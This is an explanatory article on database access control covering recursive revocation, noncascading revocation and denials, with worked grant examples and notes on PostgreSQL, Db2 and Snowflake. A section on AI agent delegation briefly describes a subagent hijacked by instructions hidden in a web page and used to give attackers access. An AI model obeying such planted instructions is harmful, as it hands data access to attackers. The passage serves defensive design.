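# Noncascading Revocation and Negative Authorizations as Alternatives to Recursive Deletion

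## Grants, chains of grants and recursive deletion

Access control determines who may do what with which data in a computer system. Many systems let the owner of a file or database table give someone access together with the right to pass it on. That person grants access to others, and some of them grant it to others again. Eventually someone in this chain changes jobs or loses the trust of the person who granted them access, and the grantor revokes it. The system then needs a rule for what happens to everyone who got access through the person who lost it.

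The classic rule in relational databases is cascading revocation, which deletes a person's access and then, recursively, every grant left without a basis. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, proposed adding two alternatives to the standard database model. Noncascading revocation deletes the grant the person received but keeps the grants they made from it, with the revoker recorded as grantor. A denial leaves every grant on record and adds an explicit statement that the person must not use the privilege, which overrides any grants they hold.

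### What a grant records

A grant is a record that one party gave another a privilege on an object. Bertino and colleagues, who call it a positive authorization, write each one as six items:

⟨subject, privilege, table, time, grantor, grant option⟩

⟨B, select, T, 10, A, yes⟩ means that at time 10 user A gave user B the "select" privilege on table T, which is the right to read its rows. The time can come from a clock or from any counter that only goes up. The final "yes" means that B also received the grant option, so B can grant the privilege to others, with or without the grant option. B can also revoke the privilege from others, but only where B made the grant.

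The grant option applies to a particular privilege in a particular grant, and users can lose track of who holds it. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, give a case in which A, who created a table of employees, grants X the right to read it, with the grant option. B, who also got access from A, then grants X the right to read and insert rows, without the option. X can now read and insert rows but can pass on only the right to read. B may not know that X can pass on any rights.

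Somebody has to come first. Whoever creates a table becomes its owner, and the system itself gives the owner every privilege on the table, with the grant option. From there each grant rests on an earlier one. An earlier grant supports a later grant if four things hold:

- whoever received the earlier grant made the later one;
- both concern the same privilege on the same table;
- the earlier grant carries the grant option;
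- the earlier grant has the lower timestamp.

A chain is a series of grants, each supporting the next, that starts with the system's grant to the owner. Bertino and colleagues count a database as consistent only if every grant in it is the last in at least one chain. This rule keeps out grants that nobody had the authority to make. It also means that someone can always revoke a grant, since only its grantor can revoke it and must still hold the grant option to do so.

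The system refuses access when it finds no grant, so deleting the record of a grant is enough to take access away, provided that no other grant gives the same access. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed this default refusal among their design principles as "fail-safe defaults" and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Current databases still follow it. In the open-source database PostgreSQL, normally only the owner of a new object or a superuser (an administrator with unrestricted access) can do anything with it until one of them grants privileges, according to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*.

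### As if the grant had never happened

Griffiths and Wade worked on System R, a relational database then under development at IBM Research. They wanted revocation to leave the database "as if Gᵢ had never occurred", where Gᵢ is the grant that somebody takes back. Suppose users make the grants G₁, …, Gₙ in that order and the maker of Gᵢ then revokes it. The records should end up identical to those that would follow from

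G₁, …, Gᵢ₋₁, Gᵢ₊₁, …, Gₙ.

The recursion follows from this definition. If A grants X all rights on a table with the grant option, X grants them to Y, and A then revokes X's rights, Y must lose the rights too. This is because, when the sequence is replayed without A's grant, X has no rights to give and the grant to Y fails.

It is tricky to decide which grants would have failed without the revoked one. The recursion cannot simply stop whenever the person losing the privilege still has another grant of it, because two users can defeat that rule by granting to each other. In Griffiths and Wade's example, A grants a privilege to X, X grants it to Y, Y grants it back to X at time 15, and X later grants it to Z. If A then revokes its grant, X still appears to hold a valid grant from Y, but Y had the privilege only because X granted it.

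Timestamps let the system find which grants to delete without searching the whole graph. After a person loses a grant, the system finds the earliest grant of the privilege with the grant option that the person still holds, and deletes every grant of that privilege that the person made earlier. It then does the same for each recipient who lost a grant. In the circular case, the first pass deletes X's grant to Y, which was made before time 15. X's grant to Z survives this pass because Y's grant back to X came before it. The second pass deletes Y's grant to X, and the third deletes X's grant to Z.

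Bertino and colleagues restate the result in terms of sets. Call the current set of grants AS. Let REV be the grants of the privilege that the revoker made to the person losing it, and let CREV be the other grants whose every chain runs through a member of REV. Cascading revocation leaves

AS − REV − CREV.

A grant with even one chain that avoids REV stays.

### Eight grants

The same authors illustrate the rule with eight grants of the select privilege on one table, T. Every one carries the grant option.

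| Time | Grantor | Recipient | Supporting grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the system | A, the owner | none needed |
| 20 | A | B | system to A |
| 30 | A | C | system to A |
| 40 | B | D | A to B |
| 50 | D | E | B to D |
| 60 | C | D | A to C |
| 70 | D | F | B to D; C to D |
| 80 | E | G | D to E |

D received the privilege from B at time 40 and again from C at time 60. D granted it to E at time 50 and to F at time 70. Because D had received both grants by time 70, two chains lead to D's grant to F. Only one chain leads to each of the other grants.

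Now B revokes the privilege from D with cascade, which deletes B's grant to D. It also deletes D's grant to E, because D made that grant at time 50, when B was D's only source of the privilege. C's grant to D came at time 60, too late to support it. E no longer has the privilege, so E's grant to G is deleted too. D's grant to F stays because C's grant supports it. Five grants remain: the system to A, A to B, A to C, C to D, and D to F.

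In System R, revocation removes B's grant to D and whatever depended on that grant alone. B cannot revoke C's grant, so D, the target, can still read the table and grant access to others, while E and G, whom B may never have heard of, can no longer read it. Because C's grant to D carries the grant option, D could restore E's access with a single new grant, and E could then restore G's. This outcome is odd if one thinks of revocation as a way to shut somebody out, which was never the aim of System R's definition.

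B may also object to F's position, because B might have given D the privilege on the understanding that anyone D let in would lose it when D did. C's grant to D upsets that plan without B's knowledge. Griffiths and Wade recognized this problem and proposed an optional label. If B labels the grant to D, and D puts the same label on the grant to F, then B's revocation also removes F's grant, even if D holds other grants, unless one of them has the same label and comes from an independent source. Without labels, B cannot predict whether F will keep access, because B cannot see D's other grants.

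Cascading revocation makes sense when a grant was a mistake or its recipient has abused it, but it suits ordinary staff changes badly. Bertino and colleagues give the example of an employee who is promoted and no longer needs some old privileges. Neither the employee nor the colleagues to whom the employee gave access did anything wrong, but a cascade deletes the colleagues' grants and everything granted from those. Somebody then has to reissue them all, and application programs that depended on them are invalid in the meantime. This drawback still exists in PostgreSQL, where revoking a person's grant option can take the privilege from everyone who got it from that person "directly or through a chain of grants", according to the copy of the manual in Crunchy Data's *Privileges*.

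### The same shape among AI agents

Here, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read data, call services and change things on a user's behalf. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe a grant as giving an agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, much as the database authors use the word. The agent may then hand parts of the job to other agents. A subagent is an AI agent that another AI agent has started, or has given work and access.

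Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a concrete example. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window (the text the model has in front of it), instructions, tools and permissions. By default it inherits the main conversation's tools, but the user can restrict it to a shorter list. Subagents can use a tool called Agent to start subagents of their own, down to a fifth level. Subagents at the fifth level do not get this tool, and the user can withhold it from any other subagent too. The Agent tool is roughly equivalent to the grant option, because a subagent without it can do its own work but cannot start other subagents.

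Letting a subagent inherit all of its parent's access by default is convenient but risky. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that each subagent should have its own identity and only the tools and data that its task needs. If a subagent acts under its parent's name, there is no separate record of what it received, and its access cannot be revoked without also revoking the parent's. In the delegation scheme in *Bounded Agents* (2026), authority passes from user to orchestrator (the agent that coordinates the others) to subagent to tool, and the permitted scope can only narrow at each step. Similarly, in System R, nobody can grant a privilege they do not hold.

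The eight grants could also describe software. Let A be a user who owns a table of customer records, B and C two orchestrators, and D a research subagent that both of them use. E, F and G are subagents further down. It is plausible for an agent to have two parents, as D does. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and found agents with more than one parent in 13 of them. The sample is too small to tell us much about how common sharing is in practice, but it shows that a simple tree, with one parent for each agent, is not always enough.

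Unlike System R, the recent agent models do not check whether each grant in a chain is older than the next. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as authorized exactly when some path of grants leads to it from the owner. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same test, starting from a set of trusted roots. Circular grants do no harm under such a test, since no path from the owner leads into a loop that has been cut off. When B revokes its grant to D, a path still runs from A through C to D and on to E and G, so E and G keep the access they would lose under the timestamp rule. This causes less disruption, but E now relies on authority that D had not yet received from C when it granted E access, and C may not know that E exists.

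Deleting the correct grants may not stop work already under way. System R checked a user's access to a table once per transaction, a group of commands treated as a unit, so a revocation after that check had no effect until the transaction ended. Revocation can also take effect late with agents, and the delay can be much longer. Zhou and Zhang point out that a subagent can continue working after its parent has changed the plan. A copy of the data can also remain after the access used to make it has ended.

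## Reassigning the revoked user's grants: the noncascading revoke

Suppose D, in the example of eight grants, is promoted and B revokes the privilege that B gave D. With a cascade, E and G also lose access to the table, although their work has not changed. The database also drops any views (stored queries that users can treat as tables) that required the lost privilege.

Bertino and colleagues designed the noncascading revoke for cases like this. They presented an early version at a computer security conference in 1993 and the full model in 1997. They argued that a database should offer both cascading and noncascading revocation and let the revoker choose. A 1990 working draft of the SQL standard had a similar option, but in their view it did not deal with the problems of applying it. One such problem is that someone has to be responsible for D's grants once D has lost the privilege, and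 Bertino and colleagues make the revoker responsible.

### The procedure

A request has the form ⟨y, p, t, x⟩, which means that user x revokes privilege p on table t from user y. As before, AS is the current set of grants. The system then takes these steps:

1. It collects the grants of p on t that x made to y. This is the set REV from cascading revocation. It can have several members, because x may have granted y the privilege more than once.
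2. It finds every grant that a member of REV supports and makes a copy with x as the grantor. The recipient, privilege, table, time and grant option stay the same.
3. It leaves out any copy whose recipient would be x or y. The remaining copies form the set SUP.
4. It adds SUP to the current grants and runs cascading revocation on the enlarged set.

In symbols,

rvk(AS, ⟨y, p, t, x⟩) = cascade-rvk(AS ∪ SUP, ⟨y, p, t, x⟩).

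The noncascading revoke therefore still ends with a cascade, but the cascade deletes much less because the copies now support grants that would otherwise have lost their basis.

Step 3 excludes copies addressed to x because x already had the privilege before granting it to y, so a grant from x to x would add nothing. It excludes copies addressed to y because they would be new grants from x to y, giving y back the privilege that x is revoking.

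The original timestamps matter more. E granted the privilege to G at time 80. If the system dated B's copy of the grant to E at the time of revocation, say 90, the copy would be too late to support E's grant to G, and the cascade would delete that grant. Keeping the original time of 50 prevents this. The copies themselves always have support because B's authority predates their timestamps. B must have held the grant option before first granting D the privilege, and D granted it to others only after that.

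Under System R's rule, revocation should leave the records as if the revoker had never made the grant. The noncascading revoke leaves them as if B had never granted D the privilege but had made D's dependent grants directly.

### Two ways for D to lose a grant

Suppose B revokes D's privilege without cascade. REV contains one grant, from B to D at time 40. This grant supports D's grants to E and F, so the system adds a copy of each with B as the grantor, which brings the total to ten grants. The cascade then deletes B's grant to D and D's original grant to E, which had no other support. D's original grant to F remains alongside its copy because C's grant to D, made at time 60, also supports it.

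Suppose C revokes D's privilege instead, starting again from the original eight grants. D made the grant to E at time 50, before C had given D anything, so that grant cannot have rested on C's authority. The system leaves it unchanged and copies only the grant to F. D's own grant to F also stays, this time because B's grant to D still supports it.

| Time | Original grant | After B revokes D | After C revokes D |
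|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | B to D | deleted | stays |
| 50 | D to E | becomes B to E | stays |
| 60 | C to D | stays | deleted |
| 70 | D to F | stays, with B to F added | stays, with C to F added |
| 80 | E to G | stays | stays |

In either case everyone keeps access, including D, who still has the privilege from the other grantor. D loses it only after both B and C revoke it. If both revoke without cascade, in either order, B is then the grantor for E, B and C are both grantors for F, and G still has access through E.

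After B's revocation, D can no longer revoke E's access to the table, but B can. F started with a single grant from D and now has a second one from B. Neither D nor B can remove F's access alone, because each can revoke only the grant in their own name.

Users further up the chain keep their control. A can still remove E by revoking B's privilege with cascade, because B's new grant to E depends on A's grant to B. But the chain is now one link shorter, and over years of staff changes, repeated noncascading revokes move grants toward the owner. If B leaves next and A revokes B's privilege without cascade, A becomes the grantor for E and F, whom A may never have met.

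Groups can speed this up. In the extended model, a user can grant a privilege to a group, and any member can then grant it to others under their own name. In an example from Bertino and colleagues, a table's owner grants a privilege to a group, and two members each grant it to one other person. One of these members also holds the privilege directly from the owner. When the owner revokes the group's privilege without cascade, the owner becomes the grantor for both recipients. The member with the direct grant also remains a grantor, so that member's recipient ends up with two grants. In a large group, a single command could make the revoker the grantor of privileges that dozens of people had granted.

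### Grants on views

Views complicate reassignment. An owner can use a view to give someone access to part of a table, such as the rows where some value is above 1,000. Bertino and colleagues keep System R's rule for rights on views. A user who defines a view gets a privilege on it only if they hold that privilege on every table the query uses directly. To pass the privilege on, they need the grant option on all of those tables. Recipients need no rights on the underlying tables.

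A revocation on a table can therefore affect people who never had a grant on that table. If y loses the privilege on t, y also loses it on the views that y built from t, and the grants that y made on those views lose their basis. To save these grants, x has to take y's place on each view. The system allows this only if, when y defined the view, x already had the privilege with the grant option on all the tables that the view uses directly. An older denial against x on one of the base tables also rules it out.

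If x qualifies and there are grants to save, x becomes an additional owner of the view. This protects the grants if y drops the view, because the database removes a view only when its last owner drops it.

One of the paper's examples has some grants surviving and one failing. It uses new tables, and the letters stand for new people. A owns table T1 and has granted B the right to read it, with the grant option. B can also read a second table, T2, but A cannot. B defines four views:

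- V1 and V3, each from T1;
- V2, from T1 and T2 together;
- V4, from V3.

B then lets C read V4 and D read V2.

A now revokes B's privilege on T1 without cascade, and B loses the right to read all four views. A takes over V3 and V4 and becomes the grantor for C, who notices nothing. A takes over nothing on V1, because B had not let anyone else read it. V2 is where the method fails. A has no rights on T2 and so cannot become the grantor for D, who loses access. (The sets printed with the example leave out B's grant to D, but the formal definition deletes it, because no chain of authority leads to it from T1 any more.)

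The rule could hardly be more generous to D, because if A became the grantor on V2, A would be giving out data from T2 that A is not allowed to read. A user with rights on both tables could properly take over the grant, but the procedure considers only the revoker.

### Whose grant is it now?

After B's revocation in the eight-grant example, the catalog (the database's own record of grants) lists B as having granted E the privilege at time 50. D actually granted it, and B may not even have known, but the entry no longer names D. If E later leaks customer data, an investigator who relies on the catalog will start by questioning B instead of D.

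Bertino and colleagues raise this problem themselves and suggest two remedies. The system can show the revoker which grants will carry the revoker's name, or it can log who originally made each grant. When they wrote the paper, they were still investigating such a log, which would record every authorization command users issue.

A log helps the investigator but does little for B, who has to decide whether E should have access at all. A notification is more useful for that decision, and B can act on it because B is now the person who can revoke E's grant. Its usefulness depends a lot on when the list of names arrives and how long it is. B can check two names before confirming the command, but if four hundred arrive afterwards, B will probably not read them and will still be responsible for them all.

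There is still a good reason to put B's name on the entry. Users can revoke only their own grants, so if the grant to E stayed in D's name, only D could revoke it, and only while D kept the grant option from C. After that, nobody could revoke it directly. The problem is that one field has to record both who made a grant and who is responsible for it now. A separate field for the original grantor would fix this with little change to the catalogs. When Bertino and colleagues implemented their model on simulated catalogs of a commercial database, they added just two columns, both for denials, and a third would have kept D's name with the grant.

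The recorded grantor can be misleading even when no grant has been reassigned. When a PostgreSQL superuser grants a privilege on someone else's table, the table's owner appears as the grantor, according to the manual, as quoted in the mailing-list thread *table_privileges view always show object owner as a grantor*.

### What current databases do

PostgreSQL's REVOKE command never reassigns grants. If D has passed a privilege on and someone then revokes D's grant option, the PostgreSQL source code first checks whether D still has the option from someone else. If so, it leaves D's grants alone, without comparing timestamps. If not, the command fails by default with the message "dependent privileges exist", or deletes the dependent grants too if the revoker has asked for a cascade. In the eight-grant example, B's cascading revocation would leave E and G with access, because D still has the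 grant option from C.

PostgreSQL does reassign grants when an object gets a new owner. *ACLs versus ALTER OWNER*, written in 2004 by PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane, described what happened without this step. Alice creates a table and lets everyone read it, and a superuser then makes Bob the owner. Bob cannot insert a row into his own table until he grants himself the right. He also cannot revoke the access that Alice and everyone else have, because he did not grant it. The superuser cannot do so either, since PostgreSQL treats a superuser's GRANT and REVOKE as the owner's. Somebody has to persuade Alice to revoke the grants, or return the table to her, revoke them in her name and transfer it again.

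Lane proposed replacing the old owner with the new one throughout the table's list of grants, and PostgreSQL now does this. Bertino and colleagues had a similar concern when they required that someone always be able to revoke a grant.

Making this work for every kind of object took more than a decade. Bashtanov (2014), in *BUG #9923*, reported that grants on data types and foreign servers (definitions of connections to outside data sources) kept the old grantor after the object changed owner. To revoke such a grant, someone first had to give the object back to its old owner. PostgreSQL also could not restore these grants from a backup. The developers fixed the bug in 2015, but the manual did not explain that the old owner's privileges move with the object until November 2025, when Gustafsson (2025), in *Document effects of ownership change on privileges*, added a sentence about it.

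PostgreSQL handles a departing user the same way. PostgreSQL's *Dropping Roles* describes how to remove a role (a user or group account). An administrator first runs REASSIGN OWNED, which transfers the role's objects to a successor. DROP OWNED then deletes any remaining objects and removes the role's privileges on other people's objects, and DROP ROLE deletes the role itself.

The successor becomes the grantor of whatever the departing role had granted on its own objects. But REASSIGN OWNED does not affect privileges the role held on objects owned by others, according to the command's entry in the PostgreSQL manual. The recipe would therefore reassign A's grants if A, who owns the table, left the company, but it would not reassign the grants D made to E and F if D left, because D does not own the table.

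The recipe can also fail before the role is dropped. *Mystery with REVOKE PRIVILEGE* (Knizhnik, 2026) describes a role that can read a table through a grant made by someone other than the table's owner. DROP OWNED does not remove that grant, and PostgreSQL then refuses to drop the role. An administrator has to find the grant and revoke it by hand. Lane points out in the same thread that under the SQL standard, REVOKE affects only grants made by the user who issues it or by a grantor named in the command.

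Snowflake, a cloud data platform, makes the person transferring an object choose what happens to the grants on it. According to Snowflake's *GRANT OWNERSHIP*, for most kinds of object the transfer fails if there are existing grants and the command does not specify whether to copy or revoke them. If they are copied, the new owner becomes their grantor. Revoking them first protects the new owner from unknowingly taking over somebody else's decisions about who should have access. A required choice like this would be harder to overlook than a log.

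Copying reassigns the whole tree of grants at once, whereas the 1997 procedure by Bertino and colleagues moves only the grants directly below the revoked user. If A transferred the table in the eight-grant example by copying, the new owner would become the grantor for everyone from B to G, and a later cascade against B would no longer reach D. Under the 1997 procedure, G still depends on E.

Db2 for z/OS, IBM's mainframe database, has a revoke that neither cascades nor reassigns. IBM's *REVOKE statement* describes a clause, NOT INCLUDING DEPENDENT PRIVILEGES, that leaves the revoked user's grants in place under their original grantor. This keeps the history accurate, but a later cascading revoke can unexpectedly delete those grants. In IBM's example, U1 grants a privilege to U2 and then loses that privilege without a cascade. U1 later regains it and loses it again, this time with a cascade,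 which also deletes the grant U2 received during U1's first period. Until then, an administrator with the right authority can revoke U2's grant by naming U1 as the grantor, so it is not stuck as Alice's grants were.

The clause does not fully prevent broken programs either. If U1 owns a program package that needs the lost privilege, the package still becomes invalid, and Db2 may drop objects that U1 used the privilege to create.

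The closest match to the 1997 procedure is in Catalog Manager, a BMC add-on for Db2. BMC's *Revoking privileges on specific objects*, which documents an older version, describes a screen called "Revoke Reassign". An administrator enters the name of a new grantor, and the tool writes a REVOKE command followed by GRANT commands that reissue the lost grants under that name. The new grantor can be someone other than the revoker, which could help with a view like V2 if somebody has rights on both tables. Before running the commands, the administrator can open a report of the grants that the cascade would delete, much like the notification that Bertino and colleagues suggested.

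### A new job or a stolen account

Reassignment makes sense if D's grants were sound and now need someone else to manage them. That is a fair assumption when D has moved to another department, because D had the authority to make the grants and made them for work that other people are still doing.

That assumption is a bad one if somebody stole D's password. E may then be an accomplice, or a second account that the thief set up as a way back in. If B revokes D's privilege without cascade, E keeps access and is in a stronger position than before, because the access now comes from B instead of D. A later cascade against D will not end it, and the entry's old date makes it look like a routine grant that B, a trusted colleague, made long ago. B can still revoke E's grant with cascade, which removes G as well, but only if B realizes something is wrong with E.

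The same distinction applies to AI agents. If D is a research subagent that has finished its task, the orchestrator that started it can reasonably take over the grants that other subagents still need. But if an attacker has hijacked D through instructions hidden in a web page, the orchestrator would, by taking over D's grants, endorse whatever access the attacker had D give out.

In many cases, only some of the revoked user's grants are suspect. Suppose D was honest until time 65, when a thief took over the account. The grant to E at time 50 is then legitimate, but the grant to F at time 70 is not. The timestamps could separate the two grants, but a revocation request can't specify a cutoff time. B can revoke without cascade and then revoke the new grant to F by hand, though F would still have D's original grant through C. B also has to know when the theft happened, which people often don't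 know on the day they discover it.

If B has to choose on that day, a cascade is usually safer, because legitimate grants can be reissued after the cascade deletes them, but data that an accomplice has already copied can't be recovered. B would do better still to suspend access while finding out which grants are legitimate, since the cascade deletes those too.

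## Denials that block grants without deleting them

Both kinds of revocation remove grants, but neither stops someone from granting the privilege again. Suppose B and C each revoke D's privilege with cascade in the eight-grant example. Only A, B and C can then read the table, and all three hold the grant option. Later, A, who doesn't know about the revocations, grants D the privilege. B could not have prevented this, because the catalog can record grants but not a decision to deny someone access.

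When many people can administer the same table, refusing access by default does not stop one of them from granting it later, which Bertino and colleagues see as a major problem. Denials, their second extension to the System R model, solve it by overriding both the grants a person already holds and any the person receives later (Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati 1995, in *Database Security*). Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues write in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* that revocation takes away rights a person already has, while a denial can also apply to rights the person does not have yet.

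### What a denial records

The model stores denials alongside grants and adds a seventh item, a plus or minus sign, to tell them apart:

⟨subject, privilege, sign, table, time, grantor, grant option⟩

⟨D, select, −, T, 80, B, no⟩ means that B, at time 80, denied D the right to read table T. The last item of a denial is always "no", because a denial cannot support any other record.

Issuing a denial takes the same authority as making a grant, and a chain must lead from the owner to the denial too.

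Each denial applies to one privilege on one table, so B can stop D from reading T and still let D insert rows. Denials were coarser in SeaView, an earlier database project at the research institute SRI, where a special "null" privilege denied a user all access to a table.

A denial of the right to read also takes away the right to administer that privilege. While the denial lasts, D can neither grant the privilege to others nor revoke it from them. But B cannot use a denial to take away only D's grant option and let D keep reading. To do that, B would have to revoke D's grant and make a new one without the option, and C would have to do the same.

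When the catalog stores denials, a person can hold both a grant and a denial of the same privilege. Bertino and colleagues considered ruling this out but found no acceptable way to do it. If the system deleted D's grants whenever B issued a denial, it would also delete the grant D received from C, which B has no right to revoke. If it rejected the denial because D already held a grant, it would stop B from issuing a denial that B has the authority to issue. They therefore kept both records and gave the denial precedence.

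A denial blocks a grant if both name the same person, privilege and table, no matter who issued the denial. The only grants that nobody can block are those the system makes to the owner when the table is created. Another user can record a denial against the owner, but it has no effect on the owner's access.

Only the person who issued a denial can lift it. The command to lift it deletes every denial of that privilege on that table that the issuer made against the denied person. No other records depend on a denial, so the system does not have to search for them. If A and B have both denied D a privilege on a table, D cannot use it until both lift their denials.

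### The blocking time

D may have passed the privilege on before the denial, which was legitimate, but must not do so afterwards. To separate the two periods, the model gives each blocked grant a blocking time. This is the later of two times: that of the grant itself and that of the earliest denial that blocks it. For a grant g to person u,

bt(g, u) = max( t(g), min{ t(d) : d is a denial that blocks g for u } ),

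where t(g) and t(d) are the times of the records. The minimum is needed because several people may have denied u, and u's access ended with the first denial. The maximum covers grants that arrive when a denial is already in force. If B denies D at time 80 and A grants D the privilege at time 90, A's grant has a blocking time of 90.

A blocked grant can support only those records that its holder made before the blocking time. Bertino and colleagues add this rule to the definition of a consistent database, which already required every grant to end a chain from the owner. A's grant at time 90 is blocked from time 90, so it could support only records made before then. But a grant can support only records later than itself, so this one cannot support anything while the denial stands.

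### B denies D at time 80

The paper works through a case that begins after B has revoked D's privilege with cascade. Five grants remain, and D can still read the table because of C's grant. B now denies D the privilege. (The example reuses time 80, which belonged to E's grant to G before the cascade deleted it.)

| Time | Record | Effect of B's denial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | system to A | none, and no denial can block it |
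| 20 | A to B | none |
| 30 | A to C | none |
| 60 | C to D | blocked, with blocking time 80 |
| 70 | D to F | still usable, but D cannot revoke it |
| 80 | B denies D | supported by A's grant to B |

B still cannot delete C's grant to D, but B's denial stops D from using it, which the cascade could not do. C had a reason to give D access and might object, but cannot lift B's denial. In this model, any one administrator's denial overrides the grants of all the others.

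F can still read the table. D made the grant to F at time 70, before the blocking time, so C's blocked grant still supports D's grant. D remains on record as F's grantor but has lost the right to revoke F's access. If D realizes at time 85 that F should not have the data, D has to ask someone else to act.

### Why the block stops at D

Bertino and colleagues considered blocking D's grants recursively but decided against it, saying only that it might be undesirable. To block F as well, B can issue a second denial.

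The decision fits their wish to avoid disruption, since a recursive block would interrupt colleagues' work much as a cascade does, though only temporarily. The same researchers gave a further reason in a later paper, *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism for Relational Data Management Systems* (1999). If one record can override a person's right to administer a privilege, the system must either leave the grants that person has already made alone or override them too. Leaving them alone means that they stay valid although their grantor no longer has authority. Overriding them would make administration very complicated, because checking whether a grant is valid would require looking at both who made it and who belongs to which group. The 1999 model avoids the problem by not letting anyone override administrative rights. The 1997 model lets grants stay valid after their grantor loses authority,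 and F's access is an example.

It is still possible to remove F's access from further up the chain:

- If C revokes D's privilege with cascade, D's grant to F loses its support and the system deletes it.
- If C revokes without cascade, C takes D's place as F's grantor and can then revoke the grant directly.
- If A revokes C's privilege with cascade, everything below C goes, including F's grant.
- If B lifts the denial, D can revoke the grant personally.

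B could deny C as well as D, and C would then be unable to revoke anything. The owner, A, therefore needs to be immune to denials, so that A can still revoke the chain from its start however many others lose their authority.

When D is untrustworthy, B may want to shut out both D and everyone who got access through D. With the original eight grants, B would have to find E, F and G and deny each of them as well as D. If F grants the privilege to someone new before B denies F, that denial will not block the new recipient. A cascading revocation uses the grant records to remove access from everyone who depends on the revoked grant alone.

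A denial is also less selective than a cascade because it applies to a person regardless of who granted the access. If G also had a grant directly from A, a cascade through D would leave that grant in place, while a denial against G would block it.

### What a denial is good for

The simplest use of a denial is to suspend someone's access temporarily. In a system with only grants, suspending access for a month means revoking it and granting it again, and the new grant is dated too late to support grants the person made under the old one. A denial leaves the person's grants and views in place. *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism* gives the example of a table about software projects that temporarily also contains private information. Its owner denies the consultants access and lifts the denial when the information is no longer sensitive, without having to remember or reissue any grant.

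Suspension also helps with the stolen account described earlier, where D's grant to E was legitimate but a thief made the one to F. B can block D and F as soon as the theft is discovered, while E and G keep their access. Once D has a new password, B lifts the denial against D, and D revokes F's grant. B can then lift the denial against F, which no longer has a grant to block. This works only if B suspects F. If the thief also granted access to someone B doesn't know about, that person keeps it until somebody checks D's grants.

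Mistakes are also easier to undo. If B denies the wrong person, lifting the denial puts everything back as it was, including the original grantors and times. After a mistaken cascading revocation, several people may have to make their grants again in the right order.

The third advantage of denials is that they make it easier to exclude one member of a group. Suppose every employee except Tim should be able to read a table. Without denials, someone has to grant the privilege to each of Tim's colleagues and to every new employee, or maintain a special group of everyone but Tim. A system with denials needs only two records, a grant to the employees' group and a denial against Tim.

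Members inherit a group's denials in the same way as its grants, so a group grant can be blocked for one member and still be usable by the rest. Anyone who joins a group that has already received a denial is subject to it upon joining. However, because a denial always overrides a grant, an owner who denies a whole group cannot then exempt one member with a personal grant. Later models, including the 1999 one, have rules under which such a grant can prevail.

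### Marking blocked grants

To implement the model, Bertino and colleagues added two columns to the catalog. One stores the sign of each record, and the other shows whether a grant is blocked. Whenever someone issues a denial, the system marks the grants that the denial blocks. To check a request, it then only has to look for an unmarked grant.

This makes sense because people read tables far more often than they deny each other access. Keeping the marks correct takes more work than the paper's short description might suggest. When A grants D the privilege while B's denial is in force, the system must mark the new grant immediately. When B lifts the denial, the system must check for other denials against D before it clears any marks. Groups are harder because a single mark cannot show that a group's grant is blocked for Tim alone. The implementation keeps a table of everyone's direct and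 indirect group memberships, which would let the system look for such cases.

### Why views are excluded

The model allows denials on base tables but not on views. *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism* illustrates the difficulty with denials on views using a table of funded projects and two views of it, one showing software projects and the other private projects. Matt may read the software view but must not see private projects. Some software projects are private, so their rows appear in both views.

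If the owner could deny Matt the second view, the system would have to remove the private rows whenever Matt read the first view. To do that, it would have to find every view that uses the same table, look for denials on any of them, and compare the conditions that define the views. Bertino and colleagues judged this impractical. The owner can get the same result by defining a third view, of software projects that are not private, and granting Matt access to it.

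A denial on a base table also blocks the denied user from using the privilege on every view built from that table, directly or through other views. If B denies D the right to read table T, D also can't read a view that somebody prepared for D as a harmless summary of T.

Unlike table owners, view owners are not immune to denials. A denial on an underlying table can prevent a view's owner from reading the view, but it doesn't delete the view. Users to whom the owner granted access can still read it, because the denial names only the owner.

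### Denied by a subordinate

Bertino and colleagues concede in a footnote that their rule may be too permissive, because anyone who holds a privilege with the grant option can deny it to every user except the table's creator. They give no example, but the definitions allow some awkward cases.

In the original eight-grant example, D got the privilege from B at time 40. Suppose D denies B the privilege at time 90. D has the authority to do so, and that authority comes partly from B's own grant to D. The denial blocks A's grant to B, so B can no longer read the table or administer access to it, which includes revoking D's privilege.

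If B had denied D first, D's grants would have had an earlier blocking time and could not have supported a denial against B. The first to issue a denial therefore prevails, which favors a thief who has taken over D's account, because the thief knows about the theft before B does.

The consistency rule requires a grant to have a later blocking time than any denial it supports, so D cannot deny a group that includes D. Such a denial would block D's own grants at the time of the denial, not later, and the system would have to reject the command. D therefore cannot shut everyone out by denying "public", the group that contains all users in most databases. D would have to deny people individually or through groups that D does not belong to.

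It follows from the same definitions that A cannot solve B's problem by denying D. Only grants can be blocked, so D's denial against B would stay in force, and D would no longer have the authority to lift it. A cannot lift it either, because A did not issue it. A has to remove its support, which comes from two grants, one from B and one from C. A could revoke the privilege from both B and C with cascade and start again, but this would also remove D, E, F and G. The noncascading revoke offers a gentler way:

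1. A revokes the privilege from B and from C without cascade, which makes A the grantor of both of D's grants.
2. A revokes the privilege from D without cascade. A becomes the grantor for E and F, and also the issuer of the denial against B.
3. A lifts that denial and grants the privilege to B and C again.

E, F and G keep access throughout. Only an owner who understands the model well can make the repair, and C temporarily loses access despite having done nothing wrong.

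Ruan and Varadharajan (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Authorization Delegations*, see a general flaw in earlier rules for resolving conflicts between grants and denials, which can let subordinates deny access to the people who delegated it to them. In their example, the chairman of a company creates a file and gives executive committee members the right to read it and to pass that right on. The members pass it to their managers, and a manager then denies read access to the committee member who granted it, or even to the chairman. The 1997 model would protect the chairman, as the file's owner, but not the committee member. Ruan and Varadharajan worry that people will stop delegating if it puts their own access at risk, so they forbid anyone from denying access to a person further up the same chain of delegation.

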